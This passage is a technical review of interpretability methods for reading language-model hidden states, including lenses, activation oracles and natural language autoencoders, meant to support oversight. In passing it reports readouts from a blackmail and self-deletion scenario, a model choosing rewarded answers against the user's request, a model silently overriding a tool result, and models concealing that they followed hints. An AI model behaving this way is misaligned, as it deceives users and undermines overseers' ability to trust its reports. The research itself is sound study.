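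In one example, a user had mentioned a dangerous dose of acetaminophen. At the first word of the user's follow-up request, the phrases included "this dosage be toxic" and "that's dangerous!". On the blackmail transcript, they included "blackmail him by revealing" and "expose his affair and". The blackmail phrases show what someone might do to whom, which a list of single words doesn't. But each phrase has a maximum length, four tokens in these examples, and the sum still doesn't show how one phrase relates to another.

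At most positions, the phrases were predictions of upcoming text, but at punctuation and other boundaries they were often comments on the situation. For example, one phrase at the timestamp of the email announcing the wipe was "This would be equivalent to my own deletion". The researchers sampled continuations from the model at that point and got only ordinary text such as "2 hours ago". The comment therefore wasn't a prediction of the next few words, but this doesn't show that the model used it.

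### Pasting a state into another prompt

A language model can already write sentences, so it may be able to describe one of its own hidden states without any training. Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, do this in three steps:

1. Run the model on a text and copy the hidden state at the layer and position of interest.
2. Run it on a second prompt, such as several examples of names with descriptions, followed by the placeholder "x".
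3. Replace the hidden state at "x" with the copied one, and let the model continue writing.

The second run doesn't include the original text, so anything specific to that text has to come through the copied state. To follow how Vicuna 13B, an open model, processes "Diana, Princess of Wales", the researchers copied the state at "Wales" from successive layers. The model wrote "Country in the United Kingdom" when given the state from either of the first two layers. By layer 4 it was describing a title held by female sovereigns, and at layer 6 it named Diana. The model seems to take in the earlier words of the name gradually, over layers where vocabulary-based lenses usually show little of interest.

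Researchers can also use the method to answer questions. For example, they copied the state for a company into a prompt asking for its CEO. With GPT-J, another open model, this gave the right name 47.8% of the time, compared with 5.0% for a trained probe. The method did significantly better than the probe on six of twelve kinds of question. However, the researchers tried every layer of the second run and counted the method as correct if any layer gave the right answer, but allowed the probe only one answer. Several of the probes also had very little training data.

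A correct answer also doesn't show that the copied state contained it. The state might only identify the company, and later layers could then retrieve the CEO. Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge that later computation can add information, and they claim only that one can decode the answer from the state using those layers.

### Training a model to answer questions

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about hidden states. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, made theirs from copies of the models they wanted to study. A question contains one placeholder for each hidden state, and after the second layer, the method adds the state $v_i$ to the oracle's own state $h_i$ at that placeholder:

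$$h_i' = h_i + \|h_i\|\,\frac{v_i}{\|v_i\|}$$

The scaling gives the added vector the same length as $h_i$. The researchers trained the oracles on about a million examples of three kinds: answering questions about a model's instructions, answering yes-or-no questions about texts, and predicting the words before or after those the states came from. They also used the oracles to look for information that models had learned to hide.

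Such an oracle could answer well without revealing anything about the model's reasoning. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested this with questions such as which currency a country uses. It compared an earlier kind of trained decoder and Patchscopes with an ordinary copy of the model that was given only the text and the question. On Llama 3.1 8B, the trained decoder and the ordinary copy both averaged 64%, and Patchscopes averaged 38%. On Ministral 8B, the ordinary copy did best. When the decoder had facts stored in its weights that the model under study lacked, it tended to answer from those facts. A good score on such questions is therefore no evidence that the decoder is reporting facts stored in the other model.

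Karvonen and colleagues tested whether an oracle could extract facts that were in neither the text nor its own knowledge. They taught models facts about 100 invented people, such as Maria Silva's favourite food. They then gave a model only a person's name and asked an oracle that had never learned these facts about that person. On three open models, the full oracle's accuracy was about 14%, compared with about 5% for an untrained decoder. On Claude Haiku 3.5, accuracy reached 35%. The oracles extracted information that was only in the hidden states, but they missed most of it. When asked directly, the models answered more than 80% of open questions correctly, but they did little better than chance on yes-or-no versions, so the facts may not have been firmly represented.

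The oracles also often answered when they had little information, because their training didn't teach them to express uncertainty. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) found that giving an oracle hidden states from more positions reduced invented content roughly in proportion. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) describes another way to reduce it, which is to sample several answers and keep only those that mostly agree. This filter wouldn't catch a mistake that the oracle makes every time. The paper also recounts a test in which about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check. An oracle can also fail to name a concept that is present, which *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) calls a blind spot, so an omission is only weak evidence that a concept is absent.

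Newer oracles receive more of the model's hidden states. The one in *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) receives them from every layer of Qwen3.6-27B. A model can also learn to describe another model's states, although Li and colleagues had little success with this. Their trained decoder's accuracy on currencies fell from 79% to zero when Ministral decoded Llama's states. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) first trains an adapter to translate Llama 3.1 8B's states into a form that Qwen3-4B can use, then trains Qwen to answer questions.

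### Rebuilding the state from a description

An oracle needs training questions with known answers, which are hard to find for a model's reasoning. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid this by training two copies of a model together. One, the verbalizer, turns a hidden state $h$ into a few short paragraphs. The other, the reconstructor, sees only the paragraphs and produces an estimate $\hat h$ of the original state. Training minimises the average squared error between the two, and the researchers report the fraction of variance explained:

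$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\hat h\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\bar h\|^2}$$

Here $\bar h$ is the average hidden state. Perfect reconstruction gives 1, and always guessing the average gives 0. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, which makes it more likely to write descriptions that led to good reconstructions.

At first, a verbalizer writes nonsense when given a hidden state, so the researchers first train both copies on summaries in which Claude Opus 4.5 guesses what a model would be thinking about at the end of a text. This alone gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and joint training raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8 on three Claude models. A penalty for moving too far from the initial writing style helps keep the text readable.

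The reconstructor also lets researchers test a description by editing it. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the carrot line from the earlier rhyming experiment, and the description at the line break mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "carrots" to "cheese", reconstructed a state from both the original and the edited description, and steered the model along the difference between the two states. The model then wrote "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". This worked about half the time, and some of the other endings were odd. Replacing the hidden state with the one rebuilt from the edited description had no effect on Opus 4.6.

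A second experiment makes it less likely that the edit worked only by promoting the word "mouse". The user asked for an odd number, but the instructions indicated that even numbers would earn a reward, and Opus 4.6 usually gave an even one. Changing "rewarded" to "penalized" in the description, and steering with the difference, produced more odd numbers than steering with a random vector, although the edit didn't mention any particular answer. But Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the vector may carry the content of the edit, so that the model reacts as if the prompt had said even numbers were penalized. If so, the result wouldn't show that the original description correctly stated what the model believed.

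Their main objection is that a description can identify a hidden state without being true. Suppose a model has the state (1, 0) for texts about dogs and (0, 1) for texts about bread. The verbalizer could write "bread" for the first and "dogs" for the second, and the reconstructor could learn to turn "bread" back into (1, 0) and "dogs" back into (0, 1). The FVE would then be 1 even though every description was false.

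In practice, an autoencoder can reconstruct activations well even when most of its claims about the text are implausible. The blog post *how robust are natural language autoencoders* reports an experiment on Qwen2.5-7B in which Claude wrote deliberately false summaries for the initial training. The finished autoencoder reached an FVE of 0.68, although 99.3% of its claims about the text were implausible. Starting from normal summaries gave an FVE of 0.70, and the share of plausible claims still fell from 21% to 7.6% during the joint training. The FVE probably stays high partly because the descriptions usually quote the last token correctly. An autoencoder trained to write only the paragraph about that token reached an FVE of 0.67.

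Anthropic's autoencoder for Opus 4.6 was more accurate. According to the same post, 64% of its claims about a text's theme were plausible, but only 28% of those about names and 24% of those about other details were. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that true claims were more likely than false ones to recur at neighbouring positions, and that deleting true claims harmed reconstruction more. These checks concern claims about the text, and nobody has an equivalent way to check claims about what the model was thinking.

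Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, have since made the descriptions more accurate on Qwen3-8B. Their version takes in states from 28 layers and a weighted combination of earlier positions. In a short final stage of training, another language model rewards true claims about the text and penalises false ones. Using these rewards throughout training had made the descriptions vague. They also found that descriptions can lose useful content as reconstruction improves. In one test, the model solved maths problems without writing out its steps, and the researchers checked whether the descriptions named a plausible method. Results on this test got worse after the first part of training, while reconstruction kept improving.

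The same study answers Li and colleagues' objection better than the earlier benchmarks did. Qwen3-8B predicted things such as an essay writer's native language more accurately from descriptions of its own hidden states than from the essay itself. This held for almost every wording of the question. The descriptions therefore contained information that Qwen had extracted from the text but couldn't report when asked directly.

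### Cost and the risk of invented content

The methods differ most in how much work they need on a new model and in what can put false content into their output:

| Method | Preparation | Output | Main source of false content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobian lens | Usually 100 to 1,000 texts | Single tokens | Unrelated tokens or fragments rank high |
| Template lens | A few hundred runs of the model per word | Words from a fixed list | Associations learned from the passages |
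| Concept Lens | A token lens and light calibration | Tokens and phrases | Candidates inferred from the prompt |
| Oracle lens | Training two more models | Short phrases | Phrases that fit the state only in combination |
| Patchscopes | Little or none | Free text | Facts added by later layers |
| Activation oracle | 10 GPU-hours for an 8-billion-parameter model | Answers to questions | Guesses from the question or the oracle's own knowledge |
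| Natural language autoencoder | About 580 GPU-hours for a 27-billion-parameter model, after initial training | A few paragraphs | Details that help reconstruction without being true |

The two training times are for models of different sizes, so they exaggerate the difference between the methods. To read one hidden state, a token lens needs one extra matrix multiplication, while a natural language autoencoder writes about 500 tokens. Describing every position in a text of 10,000 tokens would take about five million tokens, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this impractical for much longer texts.

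The question put to an oracle can suggest an answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and found that rewording a question could raise or lower the oracles' scores by ten percentage points. An autoencoder describes a hidden state without being asked a question, so an unexpected theme in its descriptions is better evidence than the same theme in an oracle's reply to a leading question. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that the oracle lens produces fewer false phrases than an autoencoder, because the lens's reconstructor is frozen and can't adapt to them. But the lens also explains less of the hidden state, and they haven't measured how often its phrases are wrong.

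Free text is most useful for suggesting what to test. In one case, Opus 4.6 used a calculation tool that researchers had rigged to return 492, but it reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the conflict. The autoencoder's descriptions suggested that the model had already worked out 491 and used that instead of the tool's result. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then built an attribution graph, which showed that features for a number ending in 91 were already active while the model was reading the problem.

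## How reliable are the readings, and do they hold on other models?

A readout at the last layer should match the model's probabilities for the next token. There is no comparable standard for middle layers, so if one lens reads a hidden state as "spider" and another reads it as "legs", we can't tell from the state alone which is right.

### What would make a readout correct?

Every lens relies on something outside the hidden state it translates. The logit lens uses the last layer's coordinates, the tuned lens depends on its training objective, and the Jacobian lens depends on the texts it is averaged over. For Qwen3.5-9B, He and colleagues fitted a Jacobian lens and a linear map similar to the tuned lens on the same English text. The two gave different top tokens on 49% to 92% of 80 prompts, depending on the layer, so a middle hidden state may have no single correct reading.

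One way to avoid an outside standard is to use the model's own remaining layers. This method turns off attention to other positions, runs the hidden state through the remaining layers, and defines its meaning as the word that comes out. Every hidden state then has a definite label, but nobody has an independent way of finding the true meaning to check whether the definition is right. The method also ignores what the state passes on to later positions. For example, "basketball" at "Jordan" is mostly used for a word that comes five positions later.

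The question of whether the model uses a representation of spiders to get to 8 is narrower and easier. It has an answer even if the hidden state has no unique translation. Researchers have several substitutes for ground truth on this question, but each is imperfect.

Most comparisons of lenses use questions with a known intermediate concept. They assume that the model uses this concept to reach the answer, although it may have memorised the answer. They also count only one word as correct and mainly measure whether the lens finds it. If that word is "spider", a readout with "spider" and nine irrelevant words in its top ten gets full marks.

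Interventions test whether the model uses the concept, but overlapping vectors can make a swap succeed and imprecise ones can make it fail.

Agreement between methods is better evidence that a reading is correct if the methods go wrong in different ways. Nanda points out in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* that the Jacobian lens and natural language autoencoders both rely on the structure of the model's embedding space, so they could share an error. The agreement in Anthropic's arithmetic experiment is more convincing, since it was between the lens and simple averages of hidden states.

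Researchers can also train a model organism, a model with a hidden property they chose, so they know what a lens should find. But *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) reports that interpretability results on model organisms depend strongly on how they were trained. Nanda suspects that narrow training makes a model represent the trained topic all the time, which would make the property easier to find than in an ordinary model.

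### What held on Qwen 3.6 27B

Anthropic gave an advance draft of its paper to Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, so he and his students could publish a replication alongside it. They averaged Jacobians over 25 texts of 128 tokens, skipped the first four positions of each text, and used the second-to-last layer as the lens's target. They wrote new test questions suited to Qwen's abilities.

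To score readouts, they used the harmonic mean of the ranks $r_1, \dots, r_n$ that the lens gave to the correct concepts:

$$H=\frac{n}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} 1/r_i}$$

A lens can score well on this measure even if it misses a concept. If it ranks one concept first and another 1,000th, $H$ is about 2. The measure for interventions was how much a swap raised the probability of the new correct answer. The baselines were the logit lens, the Chinese word for the intermediate concept, and the answer itself.

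| Test | Result on Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|
| Multilingual questions | Replicated, for readouts and interventions |
| Misspelled words | Replicated |
| Word associations | Low scores, but relevant words ranked well above others |
| Two-step facts | Some effect, but swapping the answer worked better |
| Rhyming poetry | Failed |
| Arithmetic | Failed |
| Changing what the model reports | Weak positive effect |
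| Holding a concept on instruction | Moderate success |

Nanda counts the result on associations as a success because the test accepted only one word per passage and related words also ranked high. He blames overly easy questions for the result on two-step facts, as they used pairs such as France and Paris that may be linearly related. He suggests that an error in the experiment or a weaker model could explain the results on poetry and arithmetic.

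These explanations are plausible, but the failures involve the arithmetic and poetry swaps, which are some of the best evidence that Claude computes with the words in its readouts, and the two-step questions, which are the standard example. Nanda considers the core claims replicated. The table supports this for the claim that the lens finds concepts absent from the input and output, but much less for the claim that Qwen reasons with them.

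### Smaller models and other families

The spider example carries over to a Qwen model. Neuronpedia's *Jacobian lens*, a web page where visitors can apply ready-made lenses to open models, shows "spiders" at the top of the list when the model answers a question about the animal that spins webs. *The Jacobian lens*, a chapter of an online guide, describes fitting a lens for the small model Qwen3.5-0.8B on 100 texts, which took about 11 hours on a laptop.

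*JLence*, a code repository, documents a broader reproduction on two Qwen2.5 models and two of Google's Gemma 2 models, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. One prompt asked for the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower is located. In the largest model, the Jacobian lens ranked "Paris" first at layer 25, with "France" just below it, and the logit lens ranked "Paris" first six layers later. The prompt is a weak test of two-step reasoning, though, because the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, so a model could link the tower to the city without first identifying the country.

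Replacing "France" with "China" changed the capital, language, continent and currency together, as it had in Claude. As a control, the repository applies the same change to a question about Germany, where the answer should remain "Berlin". It did in Qwen2.5-7B, which gave "Beijing" a probability of about 0.005. In Gemma-2-9B, the probability of "Beijing" rose to 0.72, so the intervention had replaced European countries in general, not only France, with China.

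The division between automatic and flexible processing didn't reproduce at all. Swapping Spanish for French in the models' internal states made them continue a Spanish passage in French, whereas Claude had continued in Spanish. In Gemma-2-9B, removing 40 directions that summarised the lens vectors lowered accuracy on multi-step reasoning by 35.6%, but removing 40 random dimensions lowered it by 31.8%. On automatic tasks, removing the random dimensions lowered accuracy by 42.9%, compared with 17.4% for the lens directions. Anthropic's ablation instead removed the ten most active vectors at each position, but a test closer to that method, run on the Qwen models, also failed to damage reasoning selectively. *JLence* attributes the difference to scale. That could be right, but the repository's largest model has 9 billion parameters, so its results can't show that the effect appears in larger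 ones.

The clearest failure was on the two smallest versions of GPT-2. Jacobian lenses were fitted on 30 texts and compared with the logit lens on 60 new prompts by how highly each ranked the model's own next token. The Jacobian lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium, and at the remaining layer it was better by only one place in the ranking. Refitting on 150 texts didn't help.

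The Jacobian lens does worst at predicting the next token in Claude Sonnet 4.5 too, so this part of the result reveals little about intermediate concepts. A second test, on the tokens one to five positions ahead, is harder to dismiss because the lens is supposed to be sensitive to later words, yet it gave the actual ones much lower probabilities than the logit lens did. A coding error seems unlikely, because the program reproduced the logit lens exactly when the Jacobian was replaced with the identity matrix, and the slopes it computed agreed with direct measurements.

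GPT-2 may suit the logit lens unusually well. If a model keeps nearly the same coordinates in all its layers, the Jacobian has little to correct and can still add noise from the averaging. A few hidden-state dimensions with extreme values may also have distorted the average, since skipping early positions improved it. Or GPT-2 may be too small to do much multi-step reasoning for the lens to find. None of the tests distinguished between these explanations.

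Petrowitsch and colleagues note that the logit lens fails entirely on some models, such as BLOOM and Meta's OPT, so almost any correction would look impressive. The size of the improvement therefore depends partly on how badly the logit lens suits the architecture. Model size may matter as well. In *JLence*, the logit lens matched the model's own top token at least as often as the Jacobian lens in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B. At layer 19 of the 7-billion-parameter version, the Jacobian lens matched it 10.7% of the time and the logit lens 2.7%. These results aren't enough to predict how much the Jacobian lens will improve on the logit lens in a new model.

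Even the layer bands may depend on how similarity between layers is measured. The blog post *an exploration of the j lens* concludes that the early block in Gemma-4-31B is an artefact. The strongest early directions mostly added a tiny amount of probability to a huge number of tokens, many of which never appeared in the post's sample of text. The early layers looked alike largely because the similarity measure counted all these tokens equally. The post suggests that Claude's early block may be an artefact too, but this wasn't checked because doing so requires access to the model.

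### Concepts the lens misses

A word may be missing from an early readout because the lens failed to detect it. *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* presents a variant that changes the backward pass used to calculate the slopes, without changing the model's own computation. It treats the rescaling factor in each layer as a constant, simplifies the slopes of the MLPs' nonlinear functions, and divides the credit equally where an MLP multiplies two signals. These changes are meant to stop errors from building up between the last layer and the first few during the backward pass.

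On the prompt about Michael Jordan, the R-lens showed "basketball" at "Jordan" by layer 4, but the Jacobian lens didn't until layer 20. At "Verona", the R-lens ranked "Italy" first around layer 5, while the Jacobian lens ranked it below 1,000th. Where the R-lens showed words related to the current token, the Jacobian lens often showed fragments such as "euw" and "tav".

The post compares the lenses on eight open models. The R-lens had no advantage on the smallest ordinary models or on the smallest models that activate only some of their parts for each token. It had the largest advantage on the biggest model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Ablating the R-lens's vectors for the intermediate concepts in 30 two-step questions usually reduced accuracy much more than ablating those of the Jacobian lens or the logit lens. However, according to *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, the page with the fitted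 lenses, the R-lens for DeepSeek was chosen from several variants because it gave the best readings. If that choice was based on the same questions, it made the advantage look larger than it is.

The post concludes that the early layers contain content a lens can decode into words. The ablations support this better than the readouts do, since a lens could find "basketball" at "Jordan" by predicting what the next layers will retrieve. Either way, if a word is missing from a Jacobian lens readout in the first third of a model, that is very weak evidence that the model hasn't represented it.

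### False positives

A long transcript gives a lens many chances to produce a suspicious word by accident. Suppose each of 20 suspicious words appears by accident in one readout in 100,000. A transcript of 1,000 tokens read at 25 layers has 25,000 readouts, so we'd expect about five accidental appearances. Nanda expects the Jacobian lens to have many false positives and would love more data on how often they occur.

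In a comment under a review, a reader reported testing a ready-made lens for Qwen2.5-7B on a model that sometimes follows a hint in its prompt without admitting it. Labels showed when the model had done this. On new examples, the lens scored 0.746, while TF-IDF, a text-only baseline that counts words and gives more weight to rare ones, scored 0.690. The lens's lead was smaller than the margin the reader had set in advance.

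The comment never names the metric. Its use of "chance" suggests the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a random positive example gets a higher score than a random negative one, with ties counting half:

$$\mathrm{AUC}=P(s_+>s_-)+\tfrac12 P(s_+=s_-)$$

If so, 0.5 is chance, and the lens ordered about 75% of pairs correctly, compared with about 70% for the word counter.

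As a control, the reader removed the hints from the prompts but kept the labels, so the lens had no hidden behaviour to detect. It scored 0.591, with a confidence interval from 0.532 to 0.659, which is entirely above the chance level of 0.5. The reader nevertheless calls this score chance and concludes that the lens doesn't report concealment where there is none. Perhaps the model follows hints mainly on questions it finds difficult, and difficult questions have recognisable readouts with or without a hint. Part of the original 0.746 would then come from the difficulty of the questions. When the reader removed the model's written reasoning, the score was 0.620, not much higher than on the controls.

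An AUC also doesn't give a false-alarm rate, because it doesn't set a threshold for raising an alarm. *What one activation says about a silent bug* (2026) measures this rate, but for an oracle that writes free text, not a token lens. The oracle worked from a single hidden state from Qwen3.6-27B, taken at the end of a file of faulty code. On 24 matched files without the bug, its false-alarm rate was 0.005. Its reports had a net score of 0.40 for identifying the hazardous condition when the bug crashes the program, but zero when the bug only produces a wrong value. An alarm from this oracle is therefore good evidence of a bug, but the lack of one is little evidence that the code is correct.

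The choice of words used to score the readouts can matter as much as the lens. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used a Jacobian lens to predict when a model would output a marker of evaluation awareness, meaning the model's recognition that it is being tested. Anthropic's scoring method gave a median AUC of 0.531 over four benchmarks. A comparison based on a longer list of words raised the median to 0.717 at the same position. Anyone who tries several lists and reports the best one needs to test it on new data.

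Common words can inflate a score too. In the GPT-2 replication, keeping only the largest 1% of the entries in each Jacobian matrix made the lens outperform the logit lens at seven of 11 layers. But only nine different tokens ever ranked first across the 60 prompts, and all of them were filler such as commas. Listing common tokens can rank the next token fairly high without reading anything from the hidden state.

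### Breaking a score into features

A token's score can also mislead because the token has several meanings. "Bug" has a single row in the unembedding matrix, whether the text is about insects or software. Sparse Readout Prism, which He and colleagues introduced in September 2026, breaks such a score into parts. It trains a sparse autoencoder on the rows of the unembedding matrix, so that the row $w_v$ for each token becomes an average row plus a few shared features and a remainder:

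$$w_v=\mu+\sum_i z_{v,i}\,d_i+r_v$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, and $z_{v,i}$ is the amount of it in token $v$. If $\tilde h$ is the state that the lens passes to the unembedding matrix, the gap between the scores of two tokens $A$ and $B$ splits into one contribution per feature and a remainder:

$$\tilde h\cdot(w_A-w_B)=\sum_i (z_{A,i}-z_{B,i})\,(\tilde h\cdot d_i)+\tilde h\cdot(r_A-r_B)$$

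Given "The programmer reproduced the crash and filed a", Qwen3.5-2B scored "bug" 20.37 higher than "insect". The features contributed 20.43 to this difference and the remainder contributed −0.06. The features that contributed most belonged to words such as "defect", "crash" and "debug". On new sentences covering 20 ambiguous words, the contributions of eight features per meaning identified the right meaning 89.9% of the time, compared with 40.8% when the researchers shuffled the training labels.

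The decomposition is approximate. On six models, the features reproduced 72% to 81% of score gaps with the right sign and an error less than half the size of the gap. Retraining the autoencoder from a different starting point also gives somewhat different features.

The researchers checked the contributions by ablation, removing one feature's direction from $\tilde h$ and measuring how much the gap between two tokens shrank. The drop can differ from the feature's contribution because features overlap. Suppose the gap depends equally on $d_1=(1,0)$ and $d_2=(0.6,0.8)$, and $\tilde h$ is $(2,0)$. The contributions are 2 and 1.2. Removing $d_1$ leaves $(0,0)$, so the gap falls from 3.2 to 0, although $d_1$ contributed only 2.

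The contributions explained 83% to 93% of the variation in the drops, against at most 6% for random features. On the three Qwen3.5 models, the drops were about 1.3 to 1.7 times the contributions, and the researchers traced this to overlap in the two models they checked. But the ablation changes only the vector that the unembedding matrix scores, and the model runs no further layers on it. A good result therefore shows that the method explains the lens's score correctly, but not that the model uses the feature. Showing that would require changing the hidden state inside the model.

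### Checking a reading in practice

Suppose a lens shows "spider" while a model answers some question, and we want to know how seriously to take it. The lens should belong to the exact model under study. *Silent Dissent* (2026) found that the ready-made Gemma lens came from the base model, so it fitted a new one on 100 texts for the version trained to follow instructions. After that, five checks are worth making, roughly in order of effort:

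1. Look at several layers. Barez and colleagues note that the lens works best in a certain range of layers. "Spider" in six neighbouring layers of the middle band is much better evidence than "spider" in one layer near the start.
2. Look at nearby positions. A concept in use often stays in the readouts for several tokens. Persistence isn't essential, since a result can appear at a single full stop, but an isolated word deserves more suspicion.
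3. Run control prompts. Keep the wording as close as possible and change the fact that matters, for example by asking about an animal that builds dams. If "spider" still appears, it came from something else in the prompt.
4. Try a text-only baseline. Give the same text to a word counter or another language model and see whether it reaches the same conclusion. If it does, the lens may still be right, but it has added nothing that the text didn't already reveal.
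5. Intervene. Swap "spider" for "ant" and see whether the answer becomes 6. Then make the same swap on a question about cows, where the answer should stay at 4.

The last control, the question about Germany, is easy to forget, but without it the swap in Gemma-2-9B would have looked like the strongest success in the *JLence* reproduction.

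## What do the readings add to the reasoning a model writes out?

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and anyone can read that text without a lens. A lens adds information only if the model does some reasoning that it doesn't write out. How much reasoning a model can do without writing it out depends partly on its number of layers.

A hidden state can draw only on what earlier layers have produced, at its own position or at previous ones. The largest GPT-2 has 48 layers, so a chain of dependent steps within the prompt can't pass through more than 48, however long the prompt is. The last layer's output can reach the first layer only through a token that the model writes and then reads as input. Each written token can lengthen the chain by up to 48 layers. Theoretical work reviewed in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026)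 shows that these longer chains let models solve harder classes of problems.

A model can do a short calculation in one pass through its layers, as Opus 4.5 did with (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. But the intermediate results reached the top of the readouts only in the last third of the layers. At that rate, ten steps that each depend on the one before wouldn't fit in one pass, although the model might start earlier or combine some steps.

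Written text can also omit what a model represents while writing it. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply. The model counted to five, but the readouts also contained "halfway", "done" and "thoughts".

### School maths with and without written steps

Gurnee and colleagues removed Sonnet 4.5's ten strongest lens vectors on several tasks, including two that used GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. Accuracy on these problems fell much less when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered directly.

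They think the model doesn't have to hold a result in the J-space once it has written it down. After the model writes "21", for example, later positions can get the number from the text.

The ablation spared the vectors for the model's ten most likely next tokens, which suggests another explanation. Just before the model writes "21", that token is probably among the ten, so the ablation leaves its vector alone. When the model answers directly, it is never about to write "21", so the ablation can remove the vector. The model might rely on the J-space just as much in both cases, but lose the intermediate result only when it answers directly. Removing the vectors for intermediate results from the written solutions too would help show which explanation is right, though it might also stop the model from writing the numbers.

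Internal readings are more valuable when a model solves a problem without writing down its steps, because the hidden states may be the only place to look for them. But a lens won't reveal every missing step. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, it showed the sum 21 but not how the model had added 4 and 17.

### Which written tokens take the most work?

A written solution doesn't show which of its tokens were hard to produce. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, try to measure this with the logit lens. For each token $t$ that the model writes, they compare the lens's probabilities at layer $\ell$ with the model's final ones, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

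$$D_{t,\ell}=H\!\left(\frac{p_{t,L}+p_{t,\ell}}{2}\right)-\tfrac12 H(p_{t,L})-\tfrac12 H(p_{t,\ell})$$

Here $H(p)=-\sum_v p(v)\log p(v)$ is the entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical. A token settles at the first layer $c_t$ where the divergence is 0.5 or less. The deep-thinking ratio is the share of a text's $T$ tokens that settle late:

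$$\mathrm{DTR}=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbf 1\big[c_t\ge\lceil 0.85\,L\rceil\big]$$

In a model with 36 layers, this means the tokens that settle in layers 31 to 36. In one answer from OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, words such as "and" and "is" settled early, while the tokens after an equals sign and the answer "13" settled late. When "13" came up again, it settled earlier, plausibly because the model could copy it.

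Chen and colleagues tested GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B at three levels of reasoning effort each, along with DeepSeek-R1-70B and Qwen3-30B-Thinking. The questions came from three mathematics competitions and a set of graduate-level science questions. They sampled 25 answers per question and sorted them into five groups by deep-thinking ratio. The correlation between a group's average ratio and its accuracy averaged 0.687 and was positive in 30 of 32 combinations of model and test. The correlation between answer length and accuracy averaged −0.594, so longer answers tended to be less accurate.

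These correlations are weaker evidence than they seem. Each is based on five group averages, which hide most of the variation between individual answers. Preferring short answers would alone give a correlation of 0.594. Easy questions might also produce higher ratios and more correct answers, even if the ratio is unrelated to the quality of the reasoning.

Comparing answers to the same question avoids the last problem. In another test, the researchers sampled 48 answers per question, kept the half with the highest ratios over their first 50 tokens, and took a majority vote. GPT-OSS-120B, at medium effort, got 94.7% on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition. A vote among all 48 got 92.7% and used about twice as many tokens. The difference amounts to less than one of the competition's 30 problems, and voting among any half of the answers would save tokens. But keeping the shortest half, or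 the half in which the model was most confident, gave only 87.3%, so the ratio seems to help choose answers.

It is less clear that the ratio measures how much work the model does. A token settles late if the logit lens doesn't match the output until a late layer, which can happen because the earlier layers use different coordinates. *Integrated and Cross-Architecture Interpretation of LLM Reasoning* (Yauw, Kou and Yang, 2026) applied the measure to three smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. Between 46% and 76% of all tokens counted as deep, and most of these were spaces, punctuation and function words such as "the". This is nearly the reverse of the example from GPT-OSS-120B. Part of the difference may come from the definition, because Yauw and colleagues required a token to stay settled in every later layer, while Chen and colleagues used the first layer where it came close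 enough to the output.

*The Tell-Tale Norm* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) measures the length of the hidden state instead, which needs no lens. In Qwen3 models, the length rises sharply over roughly the last quarter of the layers, and it is greater when the model writes out its reasoning. It also correlates strongly with the activity of sparse autoencoder features for reasoning. But both rise towards the final layers, so they could correlate across layers without one reflecting the other.

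### Peaks of information about the answer

In *Demystifying Reasoning Dynamics with Mutual Information*, Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025) looked for written tokens whose hidden states are especially informative about the correct answer. They compared the hidden state at each token with the one the model produces when it reads the correct answer. Mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, is hard to estimate for such long vectors, so they used a substitute that is high when similar token states go with similar answer states.

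A token is an information peak if its value $m_t$ is unusually high for that solution:

$$m_t > Q_3 + 1.5\,(Q_3-Q_1)$$

A quarter of the solution's values lie below $Q_1$ and a quarter above $Q_3$. In six reasoning models solving competition maths problems, the peaks made up 0.5% to 5% of tokens. When Qian and colleagues applied the unembedding matrix to the hidden states at these peaks, the most common tokens included "So", "Hmm" and "Wait".

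Preventing the models from writing these words clearly reduced their accuracy on maths problems, while blocking the same number of other tokens chosen at random had little effect. This suggests the words matter, but not necessarily because of the information at the peaks. "Wait" often introduces a check of earlier work, so a model that can't write it may check less often.

Qian and colleagues also derive an upper bound on the probability of a wrong answer:

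$$p_e \le \tfrac12\Big[H(y)-\sum_{j=1}^{T} I(y;h_j\mid h_{<j})\Big]$$

Here $H(y)$ is the initial uncertainty about the correct answer $y$, and each term in the sum is the information about $y$ that hidden state $h_j$ adds to the earlier states. A peak that only repeats information from earlier states adds nothing to the sum. The peaks come from measuring each token separately, so the theorem doesn't show that they are the tokens that reduce errors.

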